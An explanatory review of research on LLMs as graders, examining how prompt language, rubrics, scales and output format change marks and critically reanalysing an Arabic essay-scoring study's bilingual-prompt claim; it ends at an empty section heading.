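# How prompt language, rubrics and output format affect grades assigned by large language models

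## What a grading prompt contains and how its grades are checked

Testing companies have long used computer programs that measure features of an essay, such as its grammar and organisation, and combine them in a formula fitted to human raters' marks. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, needs no such formula. It has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue any text it receives. To get a mark, a teacher writes a request that includes the student's answer, and the model replies with text that includes a number. The full text of the request is called the grading prompt.

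This saves work, since nobody has to collect marked essays and train a program on them, but it also removes a safeguard. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* that the older programs are designed to predict human ratings, whereas an LLM that has only been given a prompt has no explicit connection to them. The LLM's reply also depends on the whole prompt, so details that a human marker would ignore can change the mark. Whoever writes the prompt must choose a language for the instructions, whether to include marking criteria and a model answer, and whether to let the model explain its mark or ask only for a number, and any of these choices could affect a student's mark.

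### The parts of a grading prompt

Here is a short invented prompt for a school science test, split into its parts.

| Part | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Instructions | You are marking a school science test. Mark the student's answer using the rubric and the standard answer. |
| Question | Why do wet clothes dry faster on a windy day? |
| Rubric | One mark for each point: (a) water evaporates from the clothes; (b) wind carries the damp air away; (c) water evaporates faster into drier air. |
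| Standard answer | Water evaporates from the cloth. The wind replaces the damp air around it with drier air, so the water evaporates faster. |
| Scale | 0 (poor), 1 (fair), 2 (good), 3 (excellent) |
| Output request | Return only the final mark, with no explanation or comment. |
| Student answer | The wind takes the wet air away so more water can go. |

The rubric sets out what earns marks, and the standard answer is one reply that would earn all of them. The output request is an instruction to return only a score. Some prompts also contain graded examples, which are other students' answers with their marks. The answer in the table plainly earns point (b). Two teachers could reasonably disagree about whether "more water can go" also earns (a) or (c).

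In real prompts, marking criteria can appear outside the rubric. The prompt that Casabianca and colleagues gave to GPT-4 has the question, the rubric and the answer in separate tagged blocks, and requests a score with three short reasons. But its instructions also contain scoring rules, including one that gives a score of 0 to any answer that would frustrate a high-school English teacher.

Each part of the prompt also has its own language. If students write in Arabic, a monolingual prompt can be entirely in Arabic or entirely in English, but in the English version the model grades a translation of the student's answer. A bilingual prompt could have English instructions and leave the rest in Arabic. With two languages and six parts besides the student's answer, there are 64 possible combinations, so "the language of the prompt" is ambiguous. The bilingual prompts in *How well can LLMs Grade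 Essays in Arabic?* (Ghazawi and Simpson, 2025) have instructions and scale labels in English, and the question, rubric and standard answer in Arabic. Even the tags that separate the parts have a language. The short-answer scorer in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) uses German tags for German answers and Portuguese tags for Portuguese ones.

### Consistency and validity

A model that gives the windy-day answer a 2 is consistent if it gives a 2 again when the same prompt is repeated, reworded or translated. The grade is valid if the answer deserves a 2, which researchers usually assess by comparing the model's marks with those of trained human markers.

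Consistency is easier to measure than agreement with human graders because it needs no human marks, but there is strong evidence that a consistent grader can still be a poor one. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small LLM judges, which are models that rate text. Each scored 300 texts three times, and the texts were written by another model, not by students. One judge gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of the texts, and the other did so for 92.3%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human score. Disagreement among the nine human raters cannot explain these low correlations, because the raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average.

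The same gap appears with student work. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three leading models mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Each model then marked 165 of them five times. Each model's repeated marks were nearly identical, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) between 0.968 and 0.999. But agreement with the universities' own marks, on the measure explained below, ranged from 0.28 to 0.61. Averaging repeated marks from a model this consistent will not remove its errors.

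Human marks are an imperfect standard for checking a model's grades. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies of comparable UK work in which correlations between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. Casabianca and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with a human rater more closely than a second human did on 123 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The first human's ratings correlated at 0.79 with GPT-4's scores and at 0.70 with the second human's. The researchers add that such agreement does not show that the model had appropriate reasons for its scores. Agreement with human marks is therefore evidence that a model's grades are valid, but not proof, and an agreement figure means little without knowing how well human markers agree on the same kind of work.

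### Measuring agreement

The usual measure in research on essay marking is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares two sets of marks for the same answers:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}, \qquad D_{\text{observed}} = \sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\,O_{ij}, \qquad D_{\text{expected}} = \sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\,\frac{n_i\,m_j}{n}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of answers to which the human gave mark $i$ and the model gave mark $j$. If the two sets of marks were unrelated, the expected number would be $n_i m_j / n$, where $n_i$ is the number of answers the human gave mark $i$, $m_j$ is the number the model gave mark $j$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. The formula squares each gap between the two marks, so a disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Many papers also divide every squared gap by $(N-1)^2$, where $N$ is the number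 of marks on the scale, but this factor appears in both totals and cancels out. QWK is 1 when the two sets of marks are identical and 0 when they agree no better than chance, and it can be negative.

Suppose a human marker gives five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a severe grader gives each one mark less, so 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The squared gap is 1 for each answer, and the observed total is 5. The expected total is the sum of the squared gaps between every human mark and every grader mark, divided by the number of answers. The 25 squared gaps add up to 125, so the expected total is 125/5 = 25 and QWK is 1 − 5/25 = 0.80.

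A second grader gives 3 to everything. The squared gaps are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, for an observed total of 10. Because the grader's mark never changes, pairing it with the human marks at random makes no difference, so the expected total is also 10 and QWK is 0. This grader would pass any consistency test, because no rewording or translation would change its marks.

Ghazawi and Simpson print the formula without the division by the number of answers. As printed, it would give these two graders 0.96 and 0.80, which makes the useless one look good. It could not have produced the low scores they report, so the error is presumably only in the printed formula and not in their calculations.

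Other measures separate things that QWK mixes together:

- Mean shift is the average of the model's mark minus the human mark, and shows whether the model is more severe or more lenient.
- Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, shows how far the two sets of marks put the answers in the same order, whatever the distances between them.
- Fleiss' kappa shows how often a fixed number of raters choose the same category, beyond what chance would produce. In its usual form a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as much as one between 0 and 5.

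| Measure | Always one mark lower | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | −1 | 0 |
| Average size of the gap | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | undefined |
| QWK | 0.80 | 0 |

The grader that cannot tell answers apart looks better if mean shift is the only measure. Rank correlation measures only the order of the grades, so a grader that subtracted the same amount from everyone would still get a perfect 1, even if half the class failed as a result.

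Some algebra shows what QWK is made of. Write $h$ for the human marks and $g$ for the grader's marks:

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,\text{cov}(h,g)}{\text{var}(h) + \text{var}(g) + (\text{mean shift})^2}$$

For the severe grader, the covariance and both variances are 2 and the mean shift is −1, which gives 4/5 again. The formula also shows that QWK can rise without the model getting better at telling good work from bad. When Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 points to every mark from Claude Opus 4.6, its QWK rose from 0.393 to 0.459. When they also rescaled the marks to match the spread of the human ones, QWK rose further, to 0.491, but the average error grew from 6.7 points to 7.6. A new prompt that only makes a model less severe could raise QWK in the same way, so a study that reports only QWK leaves open whether the prompt improved the model's judgement.

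### Changes that should not matter and changes that add information

Now suppose that somebody edits the prompt and the marks change. Whether this is bad news depends on the edit.

Rewording the instructions, translating them, or requesting the mark in another format adds no information about the question or the grading standard. The student's answer is also unchanged, so the grade should stay the same. If it changes by more than the model's ordinary variation between runs, at least one of the two marks is wrong, though the change doesn't show which. This also applies when the instructions ask for only a score, because an answer deserves the same mark whether or not the model explains it.

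Adding a rubric or a standard answer gives the model information it lacked, for instance that the examiner wants evaporation mentioned by name, so some marks should change. The change is an improvement only if it brings the grades closer to the intended standard, which it may not. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, a full rubric made none of the three models more accurate. Counting changed marks is therefore a reasonable way to estimate error when somebody has only reworded the instructions, but close to meaningless when somebody has added a rubric.

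*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language programs. It includes "invariance" tests, where an edit should leave the output unchanged, and "directional" tests, where the output should change in a known way. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) apply both to LLM judges in *MAWILE*. Reordering the criteria in a rubric is an invariance test. Adding a task requirement that the text under review does not meet is a directional test, because the score should fall. Adding a rubric to a grading prompt fits neither type, because nobody can say in advance whether a particular student's mark should go up or down. It is only possible to predict how the rubric will affect the distance between the judge's marks and human marks over many answers. A judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings still passes an invariance test, as Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026)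 note in *JudgeSense*.

Describing what each level of a grading scale requires gives the model information about the standard. Replacing 0–5 with 0–100 does not, so the marks should match after conversion. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that six LLM judges' scores matched well across scales on tasks with fairly objective criteria, but much less well on open-ended writing.

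It can be hard to tell whether a change to a prompt alters only its tone or also the marking rules. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports on a university computer-vision exam that 570 students took and two people graded. A short preamble telling the model to be a strict grader raised the average error of 14 of 17 open-weights models (models that anyone can download) to at least 8 marks out of 35. The two human graders differed from each other by 2.61 marks. The increase in error came from two sentences about withholding credit rather than from the strict tone. One of those sentences forbids partial credit altogether, which is a marking rule that the human graders presumably did not follow. A model that obeys it is not grading inconsistently. However, two of the three models tested with that sentence alone stopped grading, which no marking rule could justify.

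By the reasoning above, translating a rubric should not change the grades if the meaning survives, but a single word can alter the meaning. Schnohr, Gobina and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics bias in cross-national comparative analyses*, examined a survey in which adolescents in more than 40 countries rated their own health as excellent, good, fair or poor. The researchers in charge of each national version reported that its word for "fair" had a negative slant in 25 countries, a positive one in 10 and neither in 9. Translating the word back into English did not reveal the difference. The share of adolescents who chose it ranged from 3.1% in Macedonia to 19.9% in Latvia, though real differences in health may account for part of that. Both the invented prompt above and the one Ghazawi and Simpson used have "fair" on their scales. If the translated label sounds like praise, a marker has good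 reason to give it to different answers, and the fault lies with the translation.

Accurately translated grading criteria can also go wrong if they reflect another country's standards. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) studied an LLM judge that checks models' answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. It compared a machine translation of the criteria into Japanese with a version that Japanese physicians had adapted. A literally translated criterion can require an emergency number that is of no use in Japan. The judge's verdict differed between the two versions on 17.7% of the criteria with modified text, compared with 7.3% when it graded the same material again. The ranking of the 18 models stayed largely the same. Most schools would have this problem only in subjects such as law or civics, where the right answer depends on local institutions.

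The cause of a change in grades is sometimes unclear. In exploratory checks on the same kind of health criteria, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that translating English rubrics into Spanish raised the average grade of Spanish answers. The judge may have been marking Spanish answers too low because the rubric was in English, or the Spanish rubric may have been more lenient.

Human markers who read both languages could decide between these explanations by marking the same answers with each version of the rubric. If their marks change, the translation has changed the standard, and it may be right for the model's marks to change too. If only the model's marks change, the fault is in the model's grading. The distinction therefore holds in the hard cases, as long as it is applied to how an edit changes the meaning of the prompt. Translating a plain request for the final mark changes almost only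 the wording, because there is little meaning to lose. Rubrics, standard answers and scale labels contain the standard, so an experiment that translates them along with the instructions cannot show that language alone changed the grades.

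## Monolingual and bilingual prompts in the Arabic essay experiment

Ghazawi and Simpson make the strongest claim for bilingual grading prompts. In a January 2025 preprint, they report that combining English prompts with Arabic content improved performance by 49.49% over prompts in Arabic or English alone. The figures here come from the preprint; a journal version appeared in *Computers and Education: Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025. The 49.49% is calculated correctly, but it reveals little about the effect of instruction language, because the two prompts compared both had English instructions. The gain also seems to be based on only 33 student answers.

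### The answers and the models

The student answers come from AR-AES, a dataset that Ghazawi and Simpson (2024) introduced in *Automated Essay Scoring in Arabic*. It contains 2,046 answers that undergraduates at Umm Al-Qura University in Saudi Arabia wrote to 12 exam questions. The questions come from four courses: an introduction to information science, management information systems, environmental chemistry, and biotechnology. Many of the answers are short for essays. Their average length is about 56 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the shortest has two.

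Each question has a rubric and a standard answer. The course lecturer marked the answers, and a colleague from the same faculty marked them again. Marks run from 0 to 5. The lecturers marked questions 4 and 5 out of 10, and the researchers halved those marks. The 2025 study treats the lecturers' marks as correct.

On the three questions in the prompt experiment, QWK between the lecturer and the colleague was 0.52 (question 1), 0.90 (question 9) and 0.78 (question 11). The human figures for questions 4 and 5 are less certain, because the 2024 paper gives 0.17 and 0.25 while the 2025 paper gives 0.51 and 0.79. Marks for those two questions were halved, so the lower figures may be due to a mismatch of scales.

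The experiments used five models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2, the multilingual Aya, and two models built for Arabic, AceGPT and Jais. Llama 3 came out too late to be included, and none of the five is close to a current model. Ghazawi and Simpson compared prompt languages only on GPT-4 and Llama 2.

### The sequence of prompts

For GPT-4, the researchers picked three questions at random, one of each type in the dataset. Question 1 asks students to explain the difference between data and information, with examples. Question 9 asks for the scientific definition of environmental chemistry, and question 11 asks whether genetically modified fruit is healthy to eat.

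The first prompt simply asked GPT-4, in Arabic, to mark the essay out of 5, and the replies were too irregular to compare. The table gives the QWK between GPT-4 and the lecturer for the next seven prompts. "Materials" means the question, the rubric and the standard answer.

| Instructions | Materials | Graded examples | Q1 | Q9 | Q11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, listing the permitted marks | none | none | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
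| Arabic, score only | none | none | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| English, score only | none | none | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| English | English | none | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| English | Arabic | none | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| English | English | English | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| English | Arabic | Arabic | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

As printed, the first three prompts do not contain the question, so GPT-4 apparently had to work out from each answer what the student had been trying to do. No grader could guess how to mark Question 9 without the rubric. The question asks only for a definition of environmental chemistry, but the rubric gives two marks for the definition, two for the aspects the field covers and one for its importance.

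The English materials helped surprisingly little, raising QWK by 0.11 on question 9, 0.04 on question 11 and 0.01 on question 1. Providing the same materials in Arabic raised QWK by a further 0.25 on question 9 and 0.28 on question 11, but did not raise it on question 1.

The last two prompts also contain three graded examples for each mark from 0 to 5. With these examples, Arabic materials still outperformed English ones by 0.18 on question 9. On question 11, the difference shrank to 0.03 because the English examples alone raised performance almost to the level reached with Arabic materials.

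### Where the 49.49% comes from

Ghazawi and Simpson do not show how they calculated their headline figure, but the table reproduces it exactly. It is the average of three relative changes, from the prompt with English materials to the one with Arabic materials:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.24-0.24}{0.24}+\frac{0.66-0.41}{0.41}+\frac{0.60-0.32}{0.32}\right)=\frac{0\%+60.98\%+87.50\%}{3}=49.49\%$$

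The paper also reports that English prompts improved results by about 6% over Arabic ones. Applying the same method to the two score-only prompts gives 9.5%, 3.4% and 3.7%, an average of 5.6%.

The 49.49% gain is for the bilingual prompt over an English one, and no calculation supports the claim that it also holds against Arabic prompts. Measured against the better Arabic prompt, the average gain would be 88%. But that prompt had no question, rubric or standard answer, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 88% was due to language.

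Percentages also describe changes in QWK poorly, because they depend heavily on the starting point. A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 would be a 100% gain, but the grader would still be close to useless. Average QWK over the three questions rose from 0.32 to 0.50. Applying the researchers' method to the prompts with graded examples gives an average gain of only 14%, a figure they do not report.

The prompt comparison uses only QWK, which can rise simply because a model grades less severely. The Arabic materials may therefore have changed how generously GPT-4 graded as well as how well it told good answers from bad.

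### Which part of the prompt made the difference

Both prompts behind the headline figure have English instructions. They differ only in the language of the question, the rubric and the standard answer. The result therefore supports leaving those materials in the students' language, but it is not evidence that English instructions are better than Arabic ones.

The table contains only one test of instruction language, the pair of score-only prompts. There English instructions raised QWK by 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01.

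The experiment did not include a prompt written entirely in Arabic that contained the question, rubric and standard answer. Such a prompt might have scored below, at or above 0.66 on question 9. Without it, the Arabic prompts differ from the bilingual one in both language and content, and only a design that varied the language of each part separately could distinguish the two effects.

Ghazawi and Simpson argue that the bilingual prompt did better because it let the model judge the students' answers in their original form and because its instructions benefited from the clarity of English. The results fit the first reason but don't test the second, since the prompt that did worse also had English instructions.

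The researchers also report that GPT-4 and Llama 2, which divide text into tokens, often split Arabic words into single letters because they were trained on so little Arabic. The Arabic word for "hello" becomes five tokens, while the English word is one. This makes Arabic slower and more expensive to process, and may make it harder for the models to understand. But it cannot explain the main result, because GPT-4 did better when more of the prompt was in Arabic.

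A simpler explanation is that a grader can compare an answer with a standard answer more easily when both are in the same language. A student who has memorised the lecturer's definition of environmental chemistry will reproduce its wording, and the match is easier to see when both texts are in Arabic than when one is a translation. This is only a guess, and it doesn't fully fit the data. The gain should have been largest on question 9, which has a definition to reproduce, but it was slightly larger on question 11, which calls for an argument.

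Ghazawi and Simpson also leave unclear whether the students' answers were in Arabic or English when GPT-4 marked them with the all-English prompt. They write that the bilingual approach avoided translating the answers, which implies that the English one did translate them. Their English prompt with graded examples does contain translated student answers. But they never state that they translated the answers to be marked, and they describe no procedure for translating them or checking the translations.

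If the answers were translated into English for the English prompt, its low scores may partly reflect what the translation lost. If they were not, the "English" prompt was really bilingual, with an English rubric applied to Arabic answers, and the experiment shows that the rubric should match the language of the answers. Both readings favour Arabic materials, but they have different implications for a teacher who has an English rubric and Arabic scripts. Likewise, if the answers in the score-only pair changed language along with the instructions, the small gain there doesn't isolate the effect of instruction language.

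Descriptions of the best-performing prompt are inconsistent about the language of the rubric. The preprint lists the "criteria for evaluation" among the parts in English and the rubrics among the parts in Arabic, although these are the same thing. In the prompt as printed, the heading is in English and the criteria themselves are in Arabic. The abstract of Ghazawi's doctoral thesis, *Automatic Essay Scoring in Arabic*, completed in September 2025, describes the successful combination as Arabic essays with English scoring guidelines. A teacher who followed that description would translate the rubric into English, and could produce a prompt close to the one that performed worse.

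### How many answers the figures rest on

Ghazawi and Simpson do not report how many answers were marked with each prompt. For the models they trained, they set aside 15% of the answers to each question for testing. That is 42 answers for question 1, 17 for question 9 and 16 for question 11.

Percentages elsewhere in the paper indicate that GPT-4 marked only these test answers. Without graded examples, its grades were within one mark of the lecturer's for 76.92% of answers in environmental chemistry and 81.25% in biotechnology, the courses that include questions 9 and 11. Those percentages equal 40 out of 52 and 39 out of 48, and the courses' test sets contain 52 and 48 answers. No whole number of answers out of the full sets of 348 or 318 would give those percentages. The percentage for question 1's course fits neither its test set nor its full set, so the figure of 42 is less certain.

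With only 16 answers, the grades on a couple of them can change QWK substantially. Suppose the lecturer's marks and the model's have the same average and each set has a variance of 2. The expected total in the QWK formula is 16 × (2 + 2) = 64. A single error of three marks adds 9 to the observed total and lowers QWK by about 9/64, or 0.14. Two such errors would account for the entire 0.28 gain on question 11.

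Under the same assumptions, correcting one grade that is off by one mark raises QWK by 1/64, or about 0.016. English instructions raised QWK by 0.01 on questions 9 and 11, a smaller gain.

There is some reason to take the larger gains seriously, because two questions improved by similar amounts. Both prompts were also presumably tested on the same students' answers, which makes the comparison steadier than one between two separate groups. But QWK did not change on question 1, which probably has more test answers than the other two together. If each question is weighted by its number of test answers, the average gain in QWK falls from 0.18 to 0.12.

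The researchers report one figure per prompt, without confidence intervals or repeated runs. This was common in the field, and *Large Language Models for Arabic Automated Essay Scoring* (Najjar and Syed, 2026), a review of 30 studies, still lists variation in marks between runs as an open problem.

The figures for the two bilingual prompts also appear, unchanged, in the study's main results for questions 1, 9 and 11. So Ghazawi and Simpson chose their prompt using the same answers on which they then reported its performance, although they had set aside a validation set of equal size that they could have used to choose it. Choosing the best of several prompts this way tends to overstate its performance, because part of its lead may be luck.

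Using three of the questions to choose the prompt seems to have distorted GPT-4's overall results only slightly. Without graded examples, its average QWK was 0.58 on the other nine questions, higher than the 0.50 on those three. The claim about prompt language is more open to doubt, because the study gives no figures for the rejected prompts on those nine questions.

### The Llama 2 comparison

The second test of prompt language used Llama 2, which the researchers had trained further on AR-AES answers paired with their marks. On the whole dataset, with 307 test answers, QWK was 0.51 for English instructions with Arabic content, 0.46 for an all-English prompt and 0.27 for an all-Arabic one.

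At first sight, this comparison isolates the effect of instruction language, which the GPT-4 experiment does not. If the all-Arabic prompt contained the same rubric and standard answer as the bilingual one, only the language of the instructions and headings differed between the results of 0.27 and 0.51. This is by far the study's best evidence for English instructions, and it comes from a much larger set of answers than the GPT-4 experiment.

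Ghazawi and Simpson print only the bilingual version of the prompt and do not make clear whether they trained a separate copy of the model on each version. If they trained one copy on bilingual prompts and then tested it on all three versions, the bilingual prompt would have done best partly because the model had been trained on it.

The model's marks were also erratic. Training it the same way on one course at a time produced QWKs between 0.02 and 0.09. On the whole dataset, only 41% of its marks were within one point of the lecturer's, compared with 72% for GPT-4 without graded examples, even though GPT-4's QWK was lower, at 0.45. The researchers do not comment on this mismatch between the two measures.

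The researchers conclude that Llama may not be fully adapted to Arabic. English dominates its training data, and its original tokens suited Arabic so poorly that the researchers built a new set, which cut the average token sequence from 1,532 to 410. A model that handles Arabic instructions poorly will do better with English ones. The GPT-4 results, which show a gain of 0.01 or 0.02, give no strong reason to think the same is true of a model that handles Arabic well.

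### AraBERT and later work on Arabic

None of the prompts brought GPT-4 close to AraBERT, a much smaller Arabic language model. After training on 1,432 marked answers, AraBERT reached a QWK of 0.88 on the whole dataset, while GPT-4 reached 0.45 without graded examples and 0.64 with them. In this experiment, training on marked answers helped more than any choice of prompt language.

AraBERT had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from the same lecturers whose marks it then had to predict, so it could pick up their habits as well as their standards. In the 2024 study, it gave exactly the lecturer's mark to 79% of answers. Ghazawi and Simpson compared the human markers on six questions in that study, and the second marker gave the same mark as the lecturer to at most 32% of answers on any of them. A prompt is most useful when a lecturer sets a new question and has no marked answers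 to train a model on.

A competition for Arabic essay scoring has since tested systems in that situation. In *TAQEEM 2025*, Bashendy, Albatarni and colleagues (2025) gave teams 425 marked essays on two questions and tested their systems on 840 essays on two others. The winning system, which prompted GPT-4o, reached a QWK of 0.751 and the organisers' AraBERT baseline reached 0.639, which reversed the earlier ranking. The essays were also about three times as long as those in AR-AES and the LLM was newer, so the unfamiliar questions may not fully explain the reversal.

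The winning prompt, described in *Taibah at TAQEEM 2025* (Almarwani, Alharbi and Aloufi, 2025), had instructions and a rubric in Arabic, plus 20 graded examples, all answers to one of the training questions. This is roughly the kind of prompt missing from the GPT-4 table. It worked well even though it gave the scale as 1 to 32 instead of 0 to 32, which may be why a few essays that deserved 0 received middling marks. The result shows that a strong model can mark well from Arabic instructions, but Almarwani and colleagues did not try an English version, which might have done better.

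In *Structured Prompting for Arabic Essay Proficiency*, Al Mandhari, Pham Dinh and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 195 argumentative essays by students in Qatar. The best overall QWK was 0.28. They write that all their prompts were in Arabic, but the templates they print are in English. Those may be translations for the reader, or they may be what the models received, in which case the prompts were bilingual. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4's QWK was only 0.05. Al Mandhari and colleagues contrast this with the 0.45 in the AR-AES study and attribute the gap to the difficulty of judging language skills rather than content. But their simplest prompt also had no detailed rubric or standard answer, and the essays were different, so the comparison can't show whether prompt language affected the grades.

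No replication of Ghazawi and Simpson's language comparison seems to have appeared, on AR-AES or on any other set of Arabic essays.

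## Whether instructions should be in English or in the language of the answers

The Arabic experiment does not answer this question, because both prompts behind its main result had English instructions. Other researchers have tested it more directly, though mostly with LLM judges rating translations, summaries and model output rather than student work. Their results conflict. Translating the instructions raised one model's scores sharply, lowered another's, and barely changed those of several more.

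### The argument for English

The case for English instructions has three premises:

1. Models follow instructions best in English.
2. A model can follow instructions in one language while reading an answer in another, and loses nothing by doing so.
3. The answer stays in the student's own words, so no translation can distort it.

If all three hold, English instructions with the original answer should do at least as well as any other prompt. A school that marks in several languages would also need only one set of instructions.

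The third premise is true by design. Supporters of the first usually point to training data, which for most models is mainly English. Tokenization may add to English's advantage, because models split words in some languages into many more pieces than English words. The argument also needs the second premise, which gets much less attention.

Some of the best evidence for the first premise comes from Korean. For *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for how a helper should behave in a support conversation. They worded each criterion in four ways, in both Korean and English, with instructions in the same language as the criteria. Six inexpensive models from three companies judged the same Korean conversations with both versions. Models from different companies agreed with each other less when using the Korean rubric than when using the English one. Cohen's kappa,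 which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.687 for Korean and 0.745 for English.

Most of the problems came from complicated wording. On short test conversations, kappa for plainly worded criteria was 0.83 in Korean and 0.89 in English, but for negated criteria it was 0.51 in Korean and 0.78 in English. One negated criterion required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but then recorded a violation. It gave the correct verdict when the criterion was in English. A marking rule such as "do not give the mark unless the student mentions evaporation" could lead to the same mistake.

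Han and Kim had no human verdicts to compare with, so they measured only consistency. Claude drafted all the criteria, and nobody reviewed them before the experiment, so awkward Korean may explain part of the gap. With Korean criteria, GPT-5.4 nano gave different verdicts on 24.3% of the pairs that meant the same thing, while Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, did so on at most 3.5%.

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) reports the largest gain in accuracy from using English. The researchers trained small models to judge answers in Spanish and Basque. Judges trained and tested with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the intended scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated material. But GPT-4o had written the test answers to earn particular scores on an English rubric, and the researchers then translated the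 answers. The English rubric, rather than its translation, therefore defined the correct scores.

On a second set of answers, which humans had scored, most differences in correlation were marginal. English instructions at test time still gave smaller errors, but this time training on translated rubrics worked better than training on English ones. Even the best combination graded poorly, with a mean squared error of 2.96, or a typical miss of 1.7 marks on a five-point scale.

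Two other studies found almost no difference. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) tested Jev, a model that outputs probabilities for the possible verdicts instead of writing text. When it checked answers to multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was 89.39% with English instructions and 89.21% with translated ones. When it picked the better of two responses, the figures were 67.42% and 67.02%. Liu and colleagues recommend English by default, which is reasonable mainly because it saves the work of translating.

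Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had a native speaker translate a judge's instructions into Estonian. The average scores that GPT-5 mini gave to Estonian customer-service dialogues changed very little, by less than 0.05, although rises and falls in individual scores could have cancelled out.

### Whether mixing languages is harmless

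*Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the second premise. Its judges checked whether AI coding agents had met a list of requirements. When the instructions and requirements were both in Hindi, GPT-4o judged that the agents had met 42.8% of the requirements. When the instructions were in English and the requirements stayed in Hindi, that figure fell to 23.2% for the same work on the same 20 tasks.

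Neither English nor Hindi seems to have been a problem alone. On the full set of 55 tasks, GPT-4o's figure was 44.7% with everything in English and 44.0% with everything in Hindi. Mixing the two languages changed the verdicts, but in Arabic mixing made almost no difference, with 23.7% for the all-Arabic prompt and 24.1% for the mixed one.

No human checked these verdicts, so the stricter ones may have been more accurate. Even so, a change in instruction language shouldn't halve the number of requirements a judge accepts. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o copes with mixed Arabic prompts because it saw more Arabic than Hindi in training, but this fits poorly with their other results. On the full set of tasks, the all-Arabic prompt gave only 26.2%, far below both English and Hindi.

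They also made a rare attempt to test the effect of tokenization. For each of six models, they correlated the average prompt length in tokens with the average share of requirements the model accepted, across five languages. The correlations ranged from −0.70 to 0.60, and none was statistically significant, but with only five languages a correlation has to be nearly perfect to reach significance. Prompt length is also an indirect measure of the proposed mechanism, which is that a model understands a word less well when the word is split into fragments. A better test would give the same text to models that differ only in how they split it.

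The training-data explanation is even harder to test directly, because that would require training the same model on different mixtures of languages. Researchers instead compare languages that have a lot of text online with languages that have little, but these languages also differ in many other ways.

### The argument for matching languages

One argument for writing the rubric in the language of the answers is that it can then name the exact words a grader should look for. If an English rubric requires the term "evaporation" and the answer is in Arabic, the grader must decide whether the student's word is the scientific term or an everyday word for drying. An Arabic rubric would name the term. Another argument is that criteria written in English may introduce English-speaking norms about the language or the subject.

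These two arguments could both be right, because one is mainly about instructions and the other is mainly about criteria. If so, the best prompt would have English instructions and a rubric in the students' language, like the prompt that did best in the Arabic experiment. Most studies can't test this because they translate the instructions and the rubric together.

*Towards LLM-based Autograding for Short Textual Answers* (2023) used an English prompt to have ChatGPT grade one exam answered in German and another answered in English. ChatGPT occasionally gave a lower rating because of grammar and spelling in the German answers, but it did not do this with the English ones. It may have been applying English norms to German text, or the German answers may have contained more mistakes. Because the prompt was in English for both exams, the study can't show whether German instructions would have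 prevented the problem.

The Spanish evidence, from health questions, is also suggestive. *Judging the Judges* reports that a Spanish rubric raised the grades of Spanish answers, and that English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish ones. The researchers suspected that the scores partly reflected whether the rubric and the answer were in the same language, and they restricted their main evaluation to English. The English answers may also have scored higher because they were better.

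A more controlled comparison in the Korean study suggests that matching the languages helps. On the short test conversations, the English rubric had a higher kappa than the Korean rubric in both languages, but its lead was smaller when the conversations were in Korean (0.132) than when they were in English (0.198).

Foreign norms in a rubric can cause much larger errors, even when the rubric has been translated. In one case from the Japanese experiment by Hisada and colleagues, a user described acute chest pain, and a model correctly advised calling 119, the Japanese ambulance number. The response scored 0.51 under the translated criteria, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the criteria that Japanese physicians had adapted. None of the 54 responses to this case met the translated criterion on emergency calls, while 48 met the adapted one.

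Changing a criterion's wording affected verdicts much less than changing its content. Where an LLM had only retranslated a criterion, the judge's verdict changed 10.7% of the time, not far above the 7.3% from regrading alone. Where physicians had adapted a criterion to Japan, the verdict changed 25.5% of the time. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) describes a criterion from the same family of health questions that rewards advice to use a strong prescription-only steroid without supervision. A fluent Japanese translation of that criterion would still reward dangerous advice. A teacher who borrows an English rubric therefore needs to check its criteria as well as the translation.

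### How the effect depends on the model

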